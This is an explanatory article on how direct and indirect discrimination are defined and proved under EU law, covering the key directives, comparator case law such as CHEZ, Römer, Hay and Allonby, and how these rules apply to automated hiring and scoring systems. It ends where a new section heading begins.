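# How direct and indirect discrimination are proved in EU law, and how the rules apply to automated decisions

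## The legal rules and the terms they use

European Union law forbids discrimination on six protected grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating somebody worse because of a protected ground, as when a landlord turns away Roma tenants. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. An example is a minimum height for a desk job, which excludes far more women than men. An employer or landlord seldom writes down the true reason for a refusal, and the person refused seldom sees how others were treated, so many disputes depend on what can be proved. The same law applies when a computer program sorts job applications or scores prospective tenants, but the person refused then usually knows even less about the decision.

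### Sources and scope

The oldest of these rules, Article 157 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's two founding treaties, requires member states to ensure that men and women receive equal pay for equal work or work of equal value. In *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allowed workers to rely on this rule directly against their employers, including private firms. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal status as the treaties, bans discrimination on an open list of grounds that includes all six grounds and others such as language, property and birth. But the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so Article 21 does not by itself allow claims in new areas of life.

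Most claims therefore depend on a directive, an EU law that obliges each member state to write a given result into its national law. A claimant in Lyon normally sues under the French statute, which the French court interprets in light of the directive. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), the Racial Equality Directive, covers racial and ethnic origin and applies in the widest range of settings. *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), the Employment Equality Directive, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work and in vocational training. *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) covers sex equality at work, and *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) covers sex equality for customers. An older act, Directive 79/7, covers equal treatment of men and women in state social security.

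| Protected ground | Work and vocational training | Goods and services open to the public | Social protection | Other education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes, including housing | Yes, including social security and healthcare | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes, except the content of media and advertising | Social security only | No |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | No |

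A claim outside the table cannot rely on any of these directives. If a letting agency's scoring software marks down applicants of Roma origin, they can invoke Directive 2000/43, because it covers housing. Applicants marked down for being over 65 cannot invoke any of the five directives, but national law may protect them, since the directives set minimum standards and member states can go further. Some EU laws on particular services also prohibit discrimination that the table doesn't cover. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose national rules apply from November 2026, forbids discrimination in the conditions for consumer loans on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter, including age.

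The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in 2008 to close most of this gap. Such a directive needs the consent of every government in the Council, which the proposal has never had. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission moved to withdraw it in February 2025 and revived it that July. In November 2025 the Danish government, then chairing the Council, conceded that it had not reached agreement, according to Agence Europe's *Equal treatment*. The Commission still told ministers in a letter that it was keeping the proposal and had listed it among its priority files for 2026. The gap remained in July 2026, when the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), its five-yearly review of the two directives of 2000, again described the second as a law about employment and vocational training.

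Both directives of 2000 exclude differences of treatment based on nationality from their scope, although a court may weigh nationality or country of birth along with other factors when it decides whether ethnic origin was at stake. The Court of Justice has ruled that sex as a protected ground includes gender reassignment. A rule may also disadvantage older gay men without disadvantaging older people or gay men in general. In *Parris* (2016) the Court refused to treat such a combination of grounds as a new category of discrimination where the claimant could not establish discrimination on either ground alone. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 expressly prohibits discrimination on combined grounds, known as intersectional discrimination, but only in relation to pay and only where one of the grounds is sex.

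The European Convention on Human Rights applies alongside EU law. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation to which all EU states belong. Article 14 forbids discrimination on an open list of grounds, but only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, such as the right to respect for private life. It can apply to official conduct that no directive covers, which matters when the state uses risk scores.

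### The two definitions

Under Article 2 of Directive 2000/43, direct discrimination occurs when a person is treated less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. The other three directives use the same definition with their own grounds.

"Less favourably" makes the test relative, so a claimant on a decent salary can still win if a colleague got a better one. The definition does not require intent to harm. The words "is, has been or would be" determine who can serve as the comparator, the person whose treatment is compared with the claimant's. This can be a colleague, a predecessor in the same job or, where no real person will serve, a hypothetical person. The comparator must be "in a comparable situation", so a trainee cannot complain of earning less than the director. "On grounds of" requires a link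 between the characteristic and the treatment.

That last phrase does not require the victim to have the characteristic. The Court of Justice accepts discrimination by association, where somebody suffers because of a tie to a protected person or group, and in *CHEZ* (2015) it required no close personal relationship. It has not yet ruled expressly on discrimination by assumption, where the discriminator wrongly believes that the victim is, say, Muslim or gay. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that form under the Convention, and the European Commission counts 19 member states whose legislation or case law already forbids it. The question will matter for software that guesses origin from a surname, since such guesses are often wrong.

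Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the measure is objectively justified.

"Provision, criterion or practice" covers nearly anything that an organisation applies to people generally, such as a contract clause, a condition in a job advertisement or an unwritten personnel practice. A minimum test score is a criterion. "Apparently neutral" means that the rule does not itself sort people by the protected ground. The conditional "would put" allows a challenge before the rule has caused measurable harm. "Particular disadvantage" concerns the effect on a group rather than the treatment of one person. Claimants often use statistics to show it, although the preamble to the directive allows national law to admit proof by any means.

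Under the last part of the definition, the respondent (the employer, company or authority accused) can justify the rule by showing that its aim is legitimate and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The means are appropriate if the rule in fact serves the aim, and necessary if no less harmful rule would serve it as well. A requirement of fluent Finnish may be justified for a call-centre post in Helsinki but not for a night cleaner in the same building.

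For disability, Directive 2000/78 contains a second exception. A neutral rule that disadvantages disabled people is not indirect discrimination if national law obliges the employer to remove the disadvantage through appropriate measures, such as adapted equipment or different working hours. The directive calls these measures reasonable accommodation, and employers must provide them unless the burden would be disproportionate.

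### Which discrimination can be justified

The main practical difference between the two forms is the defence available. A respondent can justify indirect discrimination with any legitimate aim that meets the test above. A respondent who has discriminated directly must rely on an exception in the legislation, and cannot argue that the treatment was reasonable or saved money.

Only two exceptions apply to racial or ethnic origin. The first is positive action, meaning measures that compensate a group for past disadvantage. The second is the genuine occupational requirement, under which member states may allow a difference of treatment where the nature of a job makes a characteristic decisive for doing it, the objective is legitimate and the requirement is proportionate. The usual textbook example is casting an actor for a historical role. This second exception covers only work, so a landlord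 or a bank that refuses people because of their ethnic origin has no comparable defence.

The lists of exceptions for the other grounds are longer, and all of them include the occupational requirement. Churches and other organisations with a religious ethos may, within limits, require their staff to hold a particular faith. Directive 2000/78 also allows national measures necessary for public security, health or the rights of others. A provider may offer a service to one sex only, as a women's refuge does, if a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. Directive 2004/113 once let member states permit insurers to charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data, but the Court of Justice struck that option down in *Test-Achats* (2011), so using a variable can be unlawful even if it predicts risk accurately.

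Age is an exception among the protected grounds. Article 6 of Directive 2000/78 lets member states allow direct differences of treatment by age if a legitimate aim, for instance in employment policy, objectively and reasonably justifies them and the means are appropriate and necessary. One example in the article is a maximum recruitment age based on the training a post requires. Direct age discrimination can thus be justified on terms close to those for indirect discrimination, so classifying treatment as direct harms the respondent's case far less for age than for ethnic origin.

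### Who decides

National courts hear the cases. When a judge is unsure what a directive means, the judge can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and the highest national courts generally must. The Court of Justice interprets the directive, often with direct hints about the case, and sends the matter back. It does not hear witnesses or settle what happened. The preambles of both directives of 2000 leave the assessment of facts that may reveal discrimination to national courts and other competent bodies, following national rules. The same evidence can therefore lead to different outcomes in different member states.

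The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the Convention, not the directives. It hears complaints against states, not private companies, and only after the complainant has tried the national courts.

Few victims of discrimination reach a court. In surveys cited by the European Commission, between 5% and 11% of those who experienced discrimination reported it. Equality bodies, the national public institutions that assist victims, exist partly for this reason. EU law long required them to do little more than assist victims, conduct surveys and publish reports, and only for discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin or sex. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) and a companion directive on sex equality at work strengthened these requirements, and member states had until June 2026 to comply.

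Under the new rules, equality bodies also deal with religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. They must be able to conduct inquiries, with effective rights of access to the information they need, and to give a reasoned assessment of a case. A member state may also entrust inquiries to another authority. Each state chooses whether the assessment is a non-binding opinion or a binding decision, which the courts can review. Each body must be able to act in court in at least one of three ways: suing on behalf of victims, joining a victim's case in support, or suing in its own name in the public interest. The last option suits cases without a complainant. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Feryn* (2008), a case about an employer's public statements on whom he would not hire, that discrimination can exist even when nobody can name a victim. The preamble to Directive 2024/1499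 also calls for resources that let equality bodies assess whether automated systems comply with non-discrimination law.

### The order of a case

Suppose a haulage firm rejects every applicant whose work history shows a gap of more than a year. The rule excludes 45 of the 100 women who apply and 15 of the 100 men. One of the rejected women sues for indirect sex discrimination. Her case has four steps.

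1. Comparison. She identifies the people against whom the court should measure her position. In her claim these are groups, the women and the men to whom the firm applied the rule. In a direct claim she would name a comparator, for instance a man with the same gap whom the firm invited to interview.
2. Presumption. She puts forward facts from which the court may presume discrimination. The name for this is a prima facie case. Here the two rejection rates would be the core of it.
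3. Shift of the burden. If the court accepts those facts as sufficient, it is now for the firm to prove that it did not discriminate, under a rule common to all four directives.
4. Rebuttal or justification. The firm may attack the presumption, say by showing that her figures leave out half the applicants. Or it may accept the disadvantage and justify the rule, perhaps by arguing that drivers need recent practice for safety. She can answer that a short driving test would serve safety just as well and exclude fewer women.

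In a hearing the steps overlap, because the choice of comparison largely determines whether a presumption arises. Their order still affects the outcome, because a claimant who fails at the second step loses even if the firm never explains itself. After the third step, the firm loses if it stays silent, even if its reasons were good.

### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks, selects or decides about people. Some systems follow rules that a person wrote, such as the haulage firm's rule about gaps, and a court can read such a rule as it would a staff handbook. Others contain a model, which is a mathematical function whose details are worked out from data.

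To build a hiring model, a developer might collect 10,000 old applications and the recruiters' decisions on them. The model scores each application by giving numerical weights to features such as years of experience, degree and distance from the office. The weights are arbitrary at first. A training program compares the scores with the recruiters' decisions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this until the scores match the decisions reasonably well. The firm then scores new applications and invites, for example, everyone who scores above 70. The score measures how closely an applicant resembles the people the recruiters favoured in the past.

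If those recruiters marked women down, training fits the model to the lower marks along with the other patterns in the data. Deleting the column for sex does not reliably prevent this, because other features may act as proxies, meaning variables that are not protected grounds but correlate with one. Part-time work correlates with sex, and a postcode may correlate with ethnic origin. The model can recover much of the missing information from these proxies even if nobody intended it to.

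The definitions in the 2000 directives do not mention software, but they cover automated decisions because a cut-off score is a criterion and rejecting an applicant is a form of treatment. The European Commission therefore discusses algorithmic discrimination as a question of how to apply the existing directives. Fitting the facts to the definitions is difficult because a model with thousands of weights, or billions if the firm uses a large language model to rank CVs, contains no sentence that a claimant could quote to a judge. Its developer may also be unable to explain why one applicant scored 69 and another 71.

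## Who counts as being in a comparable situation

A claim of direct discrimination requires a comparator in a comparable situation, so the parties often dispute which differences between the claimant and the comparator matter. The definition of indirect discrimination omits the words "in a comparable situation" and compares a group with "other persons", so the choice there is mainly about which groups to compare statistically.

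### Present, past and hypothetical comparators

The words "is, has been or would be treated" allow a current, past or hypothetical comparator. The hypothetical comparator, an imagined person who resembles the claimant in every relevant respect except the protected ground, is the hardest to prove. Suppose a bakery dismisses its only Muslim driver after one late delivery, and no other driver has ever delivered late. No real comparator exists, but the bakery gave a Christian driver only a warning after he dented a van. A court can infer from this how the bakery would have treated a Christian who delivered late.

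The case law on equal pay is narrower. In *Macarthys Ltd v Smith* (1980), the Court of Justice let a woman who managed a stockroom for £50 a week compare herself with her male predecessor, who had earned £60, although the two had never worked there at the same time. But it refused to let a woman rely on what a hypothetical man would have earned, because the treaty rule on equal pay, now Article 157 TFEU, requires a comparison of work that men and women have actually done. The Court applied the same rule to company pension schemes, as it recalled in *Allonby* (2004). A worker whose firm has never employed anyone of the other sex on comparable work cannot claim what someone of that sex would have earned. A woman in a workforce that had always been all-female thus had nobody to compare herself with, even if her pay was low because only women did the job.

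### Comparable for the benefit at issue

The Court worked out what "comparable" means in three cases about same-sex couples who could not marry. In *Tadao Maruko v Versorgungsanstalt der deutschen Bühnen* (2008), the pension fund for German theatres refused a widower's pension to the registered life partner of a deceased costume designer because its rules provided survivors' pensions only for spouses. The fund argued that life partnership was a separate civil status and that nothing obliged Germany to treat it like marriage. The Court focused on the survivor's pension rather than comparing the two institutions as a whole. Since January 2005, German law had treated surviving life partners like widows and widowers for the state pension, and the Munich court that referred the case thought they were comparable for the theatre pension as well. The Court held that the refusal was direct discrimination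 if the Munich court confirmed that they were comparable.

In *Jürgen Römer v Freie und Hansestadt Hamburg* (2011), the Court set out a method for deciding whether situations are comparable. Mr Römer had worked for the city of Hamburg for forty years and in 2001 registered a partnership with the man he had lived with since 1969. The city calculated his supplementary pension with a tax deduction for single people, which cost him about €302 a month on a pension of about €616. The Court held that situations need only be comparable, not identical, and that a court must assess this specifically and concretely, in the light of the benefit concerned. The pension was meant to replace income for the pensioner and, indirectly, for the people who lived with him. The relevant features of marriage were therefore the duties of spouses to support each other and contribute to the household, and life partners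 had owed each other the same duties since 2001. Hamburg argued that the higher pension compensated for the financial burden of a family. But married pensioners received it whether or not they had children and whatever their spouses earned, and Mr Römer had paid the same contributions as his married colleagues.

In *Frédéric Hay v Crédit agricole mutuel de Charente-Maritime et des Deux-Sèvres* (2013), the outcome depended on whether judges compared marriage with the French civil solidarity pact (PACS) in general or only for the benefit claimed. A bank gave employees ten days' leave and a bonus when they married. Mr Hay entered a PACS with a man in 2007, when French law did not let them marry, and claimed payment for both. The appeal court in Poitiers dismissed his claim because a PACS differed from marriage in matters such as the formalities, the ways of ending it and the rules on property,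 inheritance and parenthood. The Court of Justice considered these differences irrelevant because the bank paid the bonus on the occasion of a wedding, whatever rights and duties followed from it, and even gave leave for the wedding of an employee's child or sibling. For a benefit of that kind, a man who enters a PACS because he cannot marry is in the same position as a man who marries.

Under this method, the same couple can be comparable to spouses for one benefit but not for another. France's Constitutional Council had held that PACS partners and spouses were not in a comparable situation for a survivor's pension, and the Court of Justice saw no conflict between that ruling and its own conclusion about the wedding bonus.

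Under this method, a couple can point to similar rights and duties only if the state has granted them some. According to *Equal treatment of same sex couples* on sexualorientationlaw.eu, the Advocate General in *Römer* (who advises the Court before it rules) saw indirect discrimination where a state offers same-sex couples an inferior scheme or none at all. The Court did not take up the point. In *Hay*, it later found direct discrimination, a more favourable basis for claimants, where the state offered a weaker scheme, the PACS. That ruling did not settle the question for states without any scheme.

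### Equal work and the single source of pay

In equal pay claims, a man and a woman are in a comparable situation when they do equal work or work of equal value. In *Susanna Brunnhofer v Bank der österreichischen Postsparkasse AG* (2001), a bank employee earned less than a male colleague in the same grade of the collective agreement. The bank argued that he had more important functions and more responsibility and did better work. The Court held that the shared grade was not enough to prove equal work. As Thompsons Solicitors' *Brunnhofer v Bank der Osterreichischen Postparkasse AG* explains, there must also be evidence of what the two employees actually did, and a bank cannot explain a salary fixed on appointment by the quality of work that it could judge only later. The employee must prove that the work is equal, so any doubt about comparability counts against her.

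The Court looks at the nature of the work, the training it requires and the working conditions. The Law Society of Scotland's *European court considers meaning of same work* describes a 1999 case in which a health insurance fund in Vienna paid psychologists less than doctors, though both worked as psychotherapists. The Court held that people with different training may not be doing the same work even when their activities look identical.

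Since *Lawrence* (2002), a claimant has also had to show that one body is responsible for both salaries. In that case, according to Litigation Letter's *Dinner ladies not equal with refuse collectors*, female cleaners and catering staff in the schools of an English county had established equality with male gardeners, refuse collectors and sewage workers. The county then transferred the services to private firms, which re-employed some of the women at lower rates. Those women could no longer compare themselves with the county's men. The Court repeated in *Allonby* that where pay differences "cannot be attributed to a single source", no body is responsible for the inequality or could restore equal treatment.

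Ms Allonby's case shows how an employer can remove a comparator. Her college employed 341 part-time lecturers, 231 of them women. When new laws obliged it to give them benefits equal to those of full-time staff, it ended their contracts and took them back as self-employed workers through an agency. Ms Allonby claimed the same pay as a male lecturer still employed by the college. The Court rejected her claim because the college set his pay, while the agency agreed hers with her. The college's fee to the agency influenced her income, but that did not make the college and the agency a single source of pay. She had better prospects against the state pension scheme, which admitted only teachers with an employment contract. Where legislation creates the difference, the legislature is its single source, and a woman can use national statistics without naming a man at her own employer.

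In *Tesco Stores* (2021), about 6,000 workers from the supermarket's British shops brought claims, and the women among them wanted to compare their pay with that of men in its distribution centres. Tesco denied that a single source set the pay of both groups. The Court held that workers can rely directly on Article 157 for work of equal value as well as for equal work, and can compare themselves with workers at other sites if their employer is the single source of the pay at both. It thought Tesco appeared to be that source, but left the finding to the British tribunal. Whether the two kinds of work were of equal value was a separate question for experts.

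### Article 19 of the Pay Transparency Directive

Article 19 of Directive 2023/970, the Pay Transparency Directive, puts much of this case law into legislation and changes one part of it. Workers with different employers can be compared if a single source sets the elements of pay relevant to the comparison, as when a parent company fixes salary scales for its subsidiaries. Claimants can also compare themselves with workers employed at another time, as in *Macarthys*. The change is that claimants with no real comparator may use any other evidence, including statistics or a comparison with how a worker would be treated in a comparable situation. A nursery that has only ever employed women can therefore no longer defeat a claim just because no man works there.

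Member states had until 7 June 2026 to bring the directive into national law. L&E Global's *EU Pay Transparency* (2026), written in late July, named Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia as the only states to meet the deadline and added that Greece had since finished. Simpson and Dian-Hansell's *The Transposition Deadline Has Passed And Most Member States Missed It* earlier counted three states with partial laws, ten with a published draft and ten without one, including Germany, Spain and Sweden. Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* recorded on 20 November 2026 that five Austrian federal states had rules for their own public services and that no private employer in Austria was covered.

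The delay affects workers unequally. A directive does not by itself bind a private employer, but individuals can rely on its clear and unconditional provisions against the state. The Court restated in *Römer* that this applies even when the state acts as their employer. A teacher at a state school may therefore be able to use Article 19 already, while a bookkeeper in a private firm must wait for national law or persuade a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive. The bookkeeper can already rely on Article 157 for the single-source rule, but she may not be able to use a hypothetical comparator. Some states already allow one. Germany's pay transparency act of 2017, for example, covers pay that an employee of the other sex "would receive".

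### Pregnancy, differences within one group and combined grounds

A woman can prove pregnancy discrimination without comparing herself to a man, because no man can be pregnant. In *Dekker* (1990) a Dutch youth centre rejected the applicant whom its own selection committee had judged the most suitable, because she was pregnant and the centre's insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. The Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, and that it made no difference that no man had applied. In *Webb* (1994) the Court also refused to compare a pregnant woman with a man who misses work through illness.

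This special position has limits. In *Hertz*, decided on the same day as *Dekker*, the Court held that an employer may treat a woman whose illness begins after maternity leave as it would treat a sick man, even if the pregnancy caused the illness. In *Gillespie* (1996), it held that women on maternity leave could not claim full pay, because their situation was not comparable with that of a man or a woman at work.

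Disputes can also arise between people who share a protected ground. A hospital in Kraków wanted more of its staff to register as disabled, because this would reduce its contributions to a state fund. It offered a monthly allowance to those who handed in a disability certificate after a staff meeting in 2013. A psychologist who had handed in hers in 2011 received nothing. In *Szpital Kliniczny* (2021) the Court held that Directive 2000/78 also protects a disabled worker against being treated worse than other disabled workers. Otherwise an employer could favour some members of a protected group and cite this as proof that it did not discriminate against the rest.

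*Parris*, the Irish case in which the Court declined to recognise a combined ground, also depended on the choice of comparator. Dr Parris entered a civil partnership in the United Kingdom at 63. His pension scheme provided for a surviving partner only if the member had married or registered a partnership before turning 60. The scheme would also have excluded a heterosexual colleague who married at 63, so on that comparison it treated both men alike. But a heterosexual colleague of the same age could have married before 60, whereas Irish law recognised no civil partnerships until Dr Parris was 64. Only gay employees above a certain age could not have met the condition, and neither sexual orientation nor age alone describes that group. Advocate General Kokott had advised the Court to find discrimination.

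### The Strasbourg test

The European Court of Human Rights asks under Article 14 of the Convention whether two people are in "analogous, or relevantly similar" situations. It too considers the purpose of the measure, but it has sometimes compared whole relationships. In *Burden* (2008), two elderly sisters who had always lived together complained that the survivor would have to pay inheritance tax on their house, whereas a spouse or civil partner would not. The judges held that the bond between sisters differs in kind from marriage, so the sisters lost and the state did not have to justify the tax. Under the method of *Hay*, the judges would have asked what the exemption was for. If it was meant to protect a shared home, the sisters would have had a strong argument that their situation was comparable.

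Even people who were in the same place as the claimant may not be in a comparable situation. *Use of Equality Data in Non-Discrimination Legal Casework* (Ilieva, 2022) summarises *Muhammad v. Spain*, in which a man argued that police had checked his identity because of his ethnic origin and had stopped nobody from the majority population on the same street before, during or after the check. The European Court of Human Rights found this insufficient and accepted the Spanish courts' finding that his attitude, not his ethnicity, had prompted the check.

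In *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that states also discriminate when, without an objective and reasonable justification, they fail to treat differently people whose situations are significantly different. Mr Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, came second of sixty candidates in a Greek examination for chartered accountants. The authorities refused to appoint him because he had a criminal conviction for refusing, on religious grounds, to wear a military uniform. Greece applied the same rule to everyone convicted of a serious crime, but his conviction, unlike one for fraud, did not suggest dishonesty. The Court of Justice has a similar formula, under which applying the same rule to different situations can be discrimination. In the directives, the ban on indirect discrimination and the duty to accommodate disabled workers cover many such cases.

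### Whether the comparator decides the case in advance

Critics object that the choice of comparator can settle a case before anyone examines the reasons for the treatment. The American legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the command to treat like cases alike means nothing until some other rule determines which cases are alike. In *Grant* (1998), for example, a British railway company gave travel concessions to employees' partners of the opposite sex but refused them to Ms Grant's female partner. The man who had held her post before her had received them for his female partner. Compared with him, she was refused the concessions because she was a woman. The Court of Justice instead compared her with a man living with a man, who would also have been refused, and so found no sex discrimination. Directive 2000/78 now gives an employee in her position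 a claim based on sexual orientation.

The objection that two people are not in comparable situations matters more before the Court of Justice than before the European Court of Human Rights. Under the Convention, a state can justify treating similar people differently, so judges can accept the comparison and examine the reasons afterwards. The EU directives allow few justifications for direct discrimination, so respondents have a strong incentive to present their reasons as differences between the situations. An employer who cannot justify excluding somebody on grounds of cost can still argue that the person is not in a comparable situation.

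The benefit or rule at issue arguably limits which features can be used to decide whether people are in a comparable situation. In *Hay* the judges inferred the purpose of the bonus from the terms on which the bank paid it. The bank also gave leave for a sister's wedding, which made it hard to argue that the legal duties of spouses mattered. This limit is weaker against a respondent who drafts the terms carefully.

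British judges suggested another solution in *Shamoon* (2003), applying legislation that then had to comply with EU law. Ms Shamoon, a chief inspector in Northern Ireland, lost the task of appraising constables after complaints about how she did it. She pointed to two male chief inspectors who had kept the task, but nobody had complained about them, so they were not comparable. Lord Nicholls proposed that tribunals could often avoid "arid and confusing disputes" about comparators by asking first why the respondent had acted as it did. If the reason was the claimant's sex, it follows that a man in her position, the hypothetical comparator, would have been treated better. This approach helps where there is evidence of the reason, but Ms Shamoon had none and lost her case.

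Outside cases like pregnancy, abandoning comparison would go too far, because an employer who treats everybody equally badly does not discriminate. The objection to comparison is strongest where judges compare whole statuses, as in *Burden*, or make the claimant prove that the two situations match on every point. It is much weaker where they accept a hypothetical comparator and require each alleged difference to be relevant to the benefit.

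### Rankings with hundreds of variables

Suppose an employer's software ranks 8,000 applicants on 300 variables and the employer invites the top 400 to interview. A woman of Moroccan origin comes 650th and suspects she was not invited because of her origin. Almost certainly, no other applicant matches her on every variable, because even 20 yes-or-no variables allow more than a million different profiles.

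Even if she found such a person, the comparison would not help her, because a fixed model that does not use ethnic origin gives the same score to two applicants with the same entries. A court that accepted only identical comparators would therefore always find for the employer, even if the model had lowered her score because of her postcode and her years at a school abroad. The rule that situations need only be comparable prevents this. Following *Hay*, the court would ask what an interview for this post depends on, perhaps qualifications and experience, and disregard unrelated differences. The employer will answer that all 300 variables improved the model's predictions. But a variable can predict whom past recruiters preferred without being relevant to the job, so the parties will have to argue about which variables are relevant.

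Looser criteria create the opposite problem, because each side can then choose a comparator that suits it. Among 400 invited applicants, the claimant will probably find a Dutch-born man with a weaker degree, and the employer will find a Moroccan-born woman in the top fifty. A single pair therefore proves little, and the claimant has more to gain from comparing many similar applicants at once. A hypothetical comparator is easier to examine with an automated system than with a human recruiter. Someone with access to the system can resubmit her application with a different name and birthplace and see where it ranks, though this leaves proxies such as the postcode unchanged.

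Past comparators need care when a company has retrained its model. An applicant who succeeded in February may have faced different weights from one who failed in April, and the employer can argue that the update explains the difference. In pay cases, it also matters who sets the rate. If a staffing platform's algorithm fixes the hourly pay of cleaners at fifty client firms, the platform looks like the single source of their pay, and a cleaner at one firm could compare herself with a man at another. If the platform only recommends a rate and each firm decides, *Allonby* suggests that the platform's influence on pay would not be enough to allow that comparison.

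## Proving direct discrimination

A claimant who has found someone in a comparable situation who was treated better must still connect the difference to a protected characteristic. The directives require the treatment to be "on grounds of" that characteristic, but they do not require ill will. The director in *Feryn* explained that his customers did not want immigrants in their homes, and the Court of Justice still classed such statements as direct discrimination. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court held that it was enough for ethnic origin to have "determined the decision to impose the treatment".

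Direct discrimination is easy to prove when a rule explicitly refers to a protected ground, as in a notice that a flat is not for Roma. When the rule uses another criterion, the claimant can show either that the rule's author chose that criterion because of the protected ground or that the criterion is inseparable from the ground.

### The electricity meters in *CHEZ*

Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ fixed the meters of all its customers there to the concrete pylons of the overhead power line, six to seven metres up. In other districts it placed meters at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's house or boundary wall. A customer in Gizdova mahala who wanted to read the meter could ask in writing for a vehicle with a lifting platform, or pay for a second meter at home.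 Ms Nikolova believed that CHEZ was overcharging her, and in 2008 she complained to the Bulgarian equality body, the KZD.

The KZD first found indirect discrimination. The Supreme Administrative Court annulled that decision, partly because the KZD had not said which other nationality had fared better. The KZD then found direct discrimination on the ground of Ms Nikolova's "personal situation", meaning the location of her shop. CHEZ appealed, and a court in Sofia referred ten questions to the Court of Justice. Cox (2015), one of Ms Nikolova's lawyers, recalls in *when all people in district are victims* that the KZD had condemned the practice repeatedly and that the company had persuaded the Supreme Court to reverse those rulings.

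The Court of Justice listed facts from which the Sofia court could presume that CHEZ had raised the meters because of Roma origin, but did not decide the reason itself. First, CHEZ did not dispute that it raised meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. Nobody had population figures for Gizdova mahala, but the Sofia court relied on its reputation as the town's largest Roma district. Second, CHEZ had asserted in other cases before the KZD that Roma were mainly responsible for damaged meters and illegal connections. The Court thought such assertions could suggest that the practice was based on ethnic stereotypes or prejudice, with racial grounds "combining with other grounds".

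Third, when the Sofia court asked CHEZ for evidence of the tampering, the company answered that the tampering was common knowledge. It also withdrew its own requests for an expert report and witnesses. Fourth, the measure applied to every household, whether or not anybody had tampered with its meter, and by the Court's reckoning it was still in force nearly 25 years after the company introduced it. This suggested that CHEZ regarded the inhabitants as a whole as potential offenders.

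None of these facts is an admission. If the pattern of districts were the only evidence, CHEZ could easily answer that it raised the meters wherever fraud was common. That answer was weaker because the company produced no figures on fraud and also raised the meters of households that had done nothing wrong.

If the Sofia court accepted the presumption, CHEZ would have to prove that its decisions to introduce and keep the practice were in no way based on the districts being mainly Roma. It would therefore fail to rebut the presumption if ethnic origin was one of its motives. The claimant's standard is lower, because she needs only facts suggesting that origin determined the company's decision.

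The Court had little difficulty with the remaining elements. The Sofia court had doubted whether the situations were comparable, since non-Roma in the district were also affected and Roma in other districts were not. The Court answered that all of a distributor's customers in an urban area are in a comparable situation as regards their meters. It found the treatment less favourable because residents could hardly check their consumption and the practice was offensive and stigmatising. Bulgarian law also required harm to "rights or legitimate interests", but the Court held that the directive does not allow this condition.

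### The same facts as indirect discrimination

The Sofia court might find the evidence of CHEZ's reasons too weak to establish direct discrimination, so the Court of Justice also examined the practice as indirect discrimination. On that assumption, the criterion was whether a home was in a district with many recorded cases of tampering. The Court considered this "apparently neutral" because, at first glance, it refers to factors "different from and not equivalent to" the protected characteristic. The claimant need not show an ethnic reason for the criterion, and a Bulgarian provision that seemed to require one was incompatible with the directive.

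The referring court had also asked whether a "particular disadvantage" must be serious or obvious. The Court held that it need not be, because "particular" means that the disadvantage falls mainly on people of a given ethnic origin. CHEZ had used pylons only in Roma districts, so the practice was liable to affect Roma in considerably greater proportions than others.

The remaining question was whether the practice was justified, and the Court interpreted justification strictly because ethnic origin was at stake. Preventing fraud, protecting people from dangerous connections and securing the supply were legitimate aims. But CHEZ had to prove that tampering had happened, how widespread it was, and why a major risk persisted after 25 years. The Court accepted that high meters probably prevent tampering. Whether they were necessary was more doubtful, because the KZD reported that other distributors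 had returned meters to normal height and were using other techniques, and the press had described meters that companies can read remotely.

Even if no alternative was equally effective, the Sofia court had to weigh the practice's harm against its aims. The Court pointed to the stigma, the customers' interest in monitoring their consumption, and the fact that most residents had apparently done nothing wrong and were not responsible for those who had. It thought the practice could not be justified on these criteria, but left the final assessment to the Sofia court.

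### Claimants outside the protected group

The Sofia court had assumed that Ms Nikolova identified herself as Roma, but she told the Court of Justice that she did not. This made no difference, because the directive prohibits discrimination on certain grounds rather than protecting certain categories of person. She suffered the same treatment as her neighbours, allegedly because of their origin.

The Court built on *Coleman* (2008). Ms Coleman, the main carer of her disabled son, alleged that her employer refused her the flexible hours it gave to parents of non-disabled children and called her lazy when she asked for time off. The Court held that treating an employee less favourably because of her child's disability is direct discrimination, even if she is not disabled herself.

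*Coleman* did not settle what happens when an employer applies the same rule to everybody and the rule disadvantages carers. *Discrimination at work* (2025), the Court's press release on the *Bervidi* case, describes a station operator who repeatedly asked for a post with fixed hours so that she could look after her severely disabled son. Her employer made some adjustments but refused to make them permanent. The Court held that the ban on indirect disability discrimination also protects such a parent, and that the employer must make reasonable accommodation for her unless the burden is disproportionate. In *Coleman*, the Court had remarked that the article on accommodation applied only to disabled people.

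Under these rulings, some claimants do not have to prove that they have a protected characteristic. If a landlord's scoring software gives a postcode a lower score because its residents are mostly Roma, a tenant there can sue without showing that she is Roma or that the software identified her as Roma.

### Criteria that cannot be separated from a ground

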